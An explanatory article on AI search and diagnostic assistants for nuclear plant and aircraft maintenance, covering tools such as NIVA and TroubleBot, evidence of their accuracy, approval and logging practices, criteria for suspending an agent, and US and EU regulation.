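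NIVA has two parts, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The Knowledge Assistant answers questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and EPRI's technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches reports of past events. These reports are the closest thing NIVA has to a case memory. Both assistants rely on search models that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

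These are mostly shared industry records. Atomic Canyon offers a related product, Neutron, for a plant's own procedures and maintenance history. An engineer with a leaking valve could use NIVA to find out how other plants dealt with similar leaks, but would probably need Neutron or the plant's own system to see that valve's repair history.

NIVA is available to commercial plants that belong to the industry bodies. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the early users in a six-month pilot. In October 2026, IEEE Spectrum reported that AI had been offered for use at nearly all 94 US reactors that year and accepted at most of them. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the report. The figure seems to cover AI tools in general, including those of Nuclearn, a competitor that says it has more than 65 US partners, so it doesn't show how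 many plants use NIVA or how often.

Users can read NIVA's answers, follow the citations and ask further questions. According to the same report, neither company's models have any part in operating a plant. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to make the operating decisions for a very long time because of the regulations and risks involved, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

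The launch coverage gives no accuracy figures, so a plant cannot tell from it how often the search returns the wrong document. Austin presented NIVA at an NRC symposium in March 2026 with a note that all the screenshots showed "unverified output". An earlier project at the Diablo Canyon plant in California aimed to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM. Nuclear Engineering International claims that this work proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors or hallucinations, but gives no error rate.

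One percentage in EPRI's material is for a different tool, an assistant for decommissioning old plants. Czeszumska (2026), in *AI in Action*, reports that it answered 80% of expert-chosen questions correctly or partly correctly in early tests, but does not give separate figures for correct and partly correct answers.

Outside nuclear power, the engineering company Worley has a similar assistant that searches its own technical documents. NVIDIA, which supplies the technology, says the system can handle more than 100,000 documents and 350 simultaneous users. It expects the time needed to find and read material to fall from over 15 minutes to a few, but this is a projection rather than a measured result.

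### The step from search to diagnosis

Austin's schedule put NIVA's troubleshooting module in the second quarter of 2026. By August, Atomic Canyon was planning a pilot for later in the year. The module is meant to suggest which equipment might have failed and guide engineers through the investigation, with a citation for each step. Access to the pilot will be restricted, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This is sensible because a tool that searches documents well can't be assumed to diagnose faults.

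EPRI has a separate troubleshooting chatbot, TroubleBot, which was in beta testing with its members in March. An engineer describes the problem and can upload drawings, manuals and design documents. TroubleBot then produces a table of the evidence for and against possible explanations, with the document and page for each item. Czeszumska's presentation doesn't report any test of whether the explanations are right, but the table has a clear advantage over a single confident answer because it shows engineers the evidence against a diagnosis before they open a machine.

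TroubleBot also collects users' feedback to improve the system. Engineers who give feedback on the day they receive advice can say whether they found it useful, but they may not yet know whether it was correct, so EPRI would need to ask them again after the repair.

Nuclearn has claimed a success in diagnosis. *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the company's model solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant, but one case can't establish a success rate. Nuclearn also plans to use training simulator data to help operators make decisions, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*. As of October 2026, the collaboration had been announced but no tool was in service.

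### Who approves advice, and what to record

A plant that introduces a diagnostic agent has to decide who may act on its advice. A reasonable rule is to base the required approval on the action. A technician can accept a suggestion to read a gauge. An engineer responsible for the equipment should approve a repair, and the operator in charge should approve any change to a control setting. The agent should not be able to approve or close its own work orders.

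Each decision needs a record detailed enough for somebody to reconstruct it later. For the chilled-water pump whose monitoring sensor seemed to read low, the log might look like this, again with invented details:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Readings | Sensor 13 psi, target 20 psi, drive output 62%, all at 14:00 |
| Retrieved evidence | Pump manual, revision D, sections 4.2 and 6.1; case 1187, similarity 0.91 |
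| Software | Version numbers of the language model, embedding model, prompt and search settings |
| Advice | Full original text, including the check and the stop conditions |
| Decision | Technician accepted the gauge check at 14:20 |
| Finding | Gauge showed 20 psi, so the sensor was reading low |
| Follow-up | Technician calibrated the sensor; it still agreed with the gauge 30 days later |

The software versions matter because an update can change the advice even when the readings and manuals stay the same. EPRI faced this problem with an AI tool that uses image and signal analysis, rather than a language model, to help analysts inspect nuclear components. In EPRI Journal (2025), an EPRI specialist explains that if the model kept changing in the field, "qualification would be impossible", because the plant would no longer be using the approved version. EPRI also ran field trials separately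 from the formal inspections, so the trial results didn't affect the inspections.

A plant should likewise keep its diagnostic agent on a fixed version and repeat the acceptance tests before switching to a new one. Keeping an online model fixed may be difficult if the supplier withdraws old versions. If the plant changes the embedding model, it also has to recalculate the embedding of every stored case, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. The old minimum similarity score will no longer be valid either.

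### Confirmed repairs and revised manuals

The pump's record should enter the case memory as a confirmed case only after the follow-up, not when the technician accepts the advice at 14:20. The wait depends on the fault. A bad cable connection might need several weeks, while a blocked filter may show a clear result as soon as the system restarts.

Failed repairs belong in the memory too, marked as failed. If the technician had replaced the sensor and found that the new one also read 13 psi, the record would help the next engineer look at the drive sooner. Leaving that record out would make replacing the sensor look more successful than it is.

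When a revised manual arrives, the person responsible for the documents should check which machines it covers, load it, and set an end date for the old revision on those machines. The old text has to remain available for investigations, but the search should no longer return it for current work. Rerunning a few saved questions will show whether the change took effect. The same person should also check open work orders, because a technician may already have printed advice based on the old revision.

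### When to switch the agent off

A plant should suspend the agent after a single dangerous instruction, such as advice to open a pump before isolating it. It should also suspend the agent if a manual for the wrong equipment is loaded, the model version changes without explanation, or the log fails. For ordinary wrong diagnoses, the plant can set a limit in advance and suspend the agent when it is reached.

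If the agent's error rate stays at the 10% measured in testing, the chance of at least five wrong diagnoses in any 20 independent jobs is about 4%, so five confirmed errors in 20 jobs would be a good reason to stop and investigate. A plant that recalculates the total after every job will see more false warnings than 4% suggests, because each check is another opportunity for the total to reach the limit by chance.

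Work has to continue while the agent is suspended, so the existing alarms and protection systems should run independently of it, and technicians need direct access to manuals and work orders through an ordinary search. Regular practice without the agent would help technicians keep the skills to use those records and would show whether the plant had come to depend on a tool still described as optional.

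### An aircraft assistant that works offline

An online agent can stop working if the plant loses its internet connection, and some plants don't want their records to leave the site. In *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management*, Rasaq, Siddula and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that runs entirely on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory.

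One system answers questions from 50 airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft. An embedding search selects passages, and a second model reads each one together with the question and ranks them by relevance. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, then writes the answer. It used about 3 GB of memory, while a model with 7 billion parameters made the computer unstable.

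The researchers compared six answers with those from a laptop that had a 16 GB graphics processor.

| Question | Small computer | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| How to resolve burning insulation | Protect, reroute and repair wiring (40.6 seconds) | Rework or replace air ducts (7.6 seconds) |
| Total cost of correcting the insulation problem | $2,552,996 (4.3 seconds) | Same figure (8.5 seconds) |
| Cause of lost DC power | Poor electrical ground, due to a badly prepared surface (9.6 seconds) | Poor electrical ground (9.5 seconds) |
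| Why a seatback can rotate backwards | A retaining pin can move and disconnect (5.8 seconds) | Same cause, with a description of the hazard (8.0 seconds) |
| What to do about the seatback | Reorient the pin (5.6 seconds) | Inspect the pins within 30 days and reorient if necessary (3.6 seconds) |
| A smoke message from the air recirculation system | Water in a duct (7.1 seconds) | Water in a duct, with instructions to replace it (4.0 seconds) |

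The small computer was fast enough for practical use on all but the first question. It was faster than the laptop on two questions, perhaps partly because its answers were shorter. Rasaq and colleagues attribute the 40-second delay to longer passages from the directive.

The content of that slow answer is a bigger problem than the delay, because the two computers recommended different repairs for the same question. Rasaq and colleagues explain that the model had combined instructions from several related directives. Their second search step couldn't exclude the irrelevant ones because it only reordered the retrieved passages. Restricting the search to the directive for the aircraft in question would be safer.

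The average fidelity score, which is the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved directives support, was 0.83. Fidelity doesn't measure omissions, so the small computer's advice to reorient the seat pin could score perfectly even though it left out the inspection and the deadline.

Offline operation also makes updates harder. The assistant uses a fixed index, so a computer in a remote hangar could keep returning a directive after the FAA had replaced it. The screen should show the date of the last document update, and the software should stop giving repair advice when that date is too old. Running the system locally is easier in a plant with room for a server. Diablo Canyon runs its document search on its own premises and isn't limited to the memory of a small portable computer.

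### US nuclear rules and guidance

Installing an agent on site may satisfy a company's confidentiality rules, but it doesn't change the rules for maintenance and diagnosis. In US nuclear plants, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 sets quality assurance requirements for safety-related equipment. Plants must control their procedures, keep records and correct the causes of significant problems. A plant may delegate some of this work but remains responsible for it, so it still answers to the regulator if an engineer follows an agent's wrong diagnosis of an emergency pump.

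The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides to see how they apply to AI. Its October 2024 report concluded that the existing framework was generally sufficient, although some areas might need clearer guidance. Regulatory guides describe acceptable ways to meet the rules, but plants can propose others. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", a change that NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes to an executive order of September 29, 2026.

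More specific guidance is still being developed. In September 2025, a working group at the NRC acknowledged that without it, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an AI application is complete. The group asked whether companies would prefer the agency or the industry to write the guidance. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which two national laboratories prepared and evaluated a mock application for an AI safety system.

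Slides from the NRC (2026) outline a non-binding approach that reviewers might use to match their scrutiny to the risk. Reviewers would consider how important the equipment is to safety, what a failure of the monitoring tool could cause, how proven the tool's technology is, and whether the tool describes a condition, diagnoses it or predicts what will happen. An agent that diagnoses faults in an emergency feedwater pump would presumably receive more scrutiny than one that summarizes records about office lighting.

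Some limits may apply even to tools that only advise. Nuclear Engineering International summarizes an analysis of the NRC's guides that found software might track radiation safety rules and draft reports, but certain tasks would still be reserved for certified professionals. Similarly, a diagnostic agent could be allowed to help prepare an assessment, but a qualified person would have to make it. Searching documents probably needs no separate approval if the search has no safety function, but any repair that follows still has to be approved.

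The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published joint principles that cover human factors, documentation and the management of AI over its lifetime (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, participants in a later international project saw value in real-time monitoring but found it hard to justify technically. They also concluded that explainability alone isn't enough where errors could have serious safety consequences.

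### Aviation rules in the US and Europe

Aviation law regulates maintenance work more directly than the tools used to search records. In the US, 14 CFR 43.13 requires mechanics to use the manufacturer's current maintenance manual, its instructions for continued airworthiness, or another method acceptable to the FAA. The EU's Part-145 rules require maintenance organisations to use current approved data and have authorised staff release the aircraft to service. A tool that only helps a mechanic find the right page may not need its own approval.

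Documents written specifically for AI have less legal force. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out the agency's approach but creates no new duties for mechanics. In November 2025, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) invited comments on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. A company can use these to prepare, but they are proposals, not requirements.

### When the EU AI Act applies

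The EU AI Act is binding law and may treat a diagnostic agent as high-risk, depending largely on whether the agent is a "safety component". As adopted in 2024, the Act defines this as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in running certain critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

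An agent that shuts down a power plant pump to prevent an accident would very likely qualify, while one that only finds manual pages for a technician probably wouldn't. The case is less clear for an agent whose advice determines whether a turbine keeps running. It may never operate the controls, but someone could be injured if it wrongly reports that the turbine is safe. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks without materially influencing decisions, but a company would struggle to argue that this exemption covers an agent that names a fault and recommends a repair.

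Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't list paper mills, so an agent in one would usually become high-risk only by another route, such as being a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under certain EU safety laws. For vehicles, marine equipment and aircraft, the Act mostly leaves the detailed requirements to those industries' own laws.

A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Organisations using a high-risk system will then have to assign competent people to oversee it and retain the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is often too short for maintenance, because a bearing can last for years and an investigator may need to know why somebody chose not to replace it.

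### Scarce experts and unclear responsibility

The shortage of experienced people is still the best argument for wider use. IEEE Spectrum describes the US nuclear workforce as highly skilled but shrinking quickly, just as demand for electricity is rising. Lauderdale, who is selling such a system, told Axios that the industry can't reach its expansion goals without generative AI. The shortage is real, though, and an engineer on a night shift could benefit from quickly finding a repair that another plant worked out ten years ago.

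EPRI is also trying to save knowledge that was never written in a work order. In a project that Czeszumska describes, experienced staff record their memories on a phone or other device. Software transcribes and anonymizes the recordings and stores them in a database that others can search by equipment, incident or type of plant. These accounts could help with unusual faults, though a memory of a successful repair still needs checking against any records of it.

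Faster access is a good reason to use an agent for search, but a weaker reason to let one diagnose faults without close supervision, because there is so little field evidence. 404 Media reports that a presentation at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium envisaged human intervention in less than 5% of normal nuclear operations. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the claims "quite concerning" and argued that other safety-critical fields typically emphasize meaningful human control.

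Responsibility is hard to divide even when a person approves every repair. If a technician fits the wrong seal, the cause could be a model error, a bad search setting, an outdated manual that the plant loaded, or a check the technician skipped. The plant may remain responsible to its regulator while disputing the cost with its supplier. Before the first job, their contract should settle who must report a discovered error to the other plants using the system, and who can inspect the logs after an accident.
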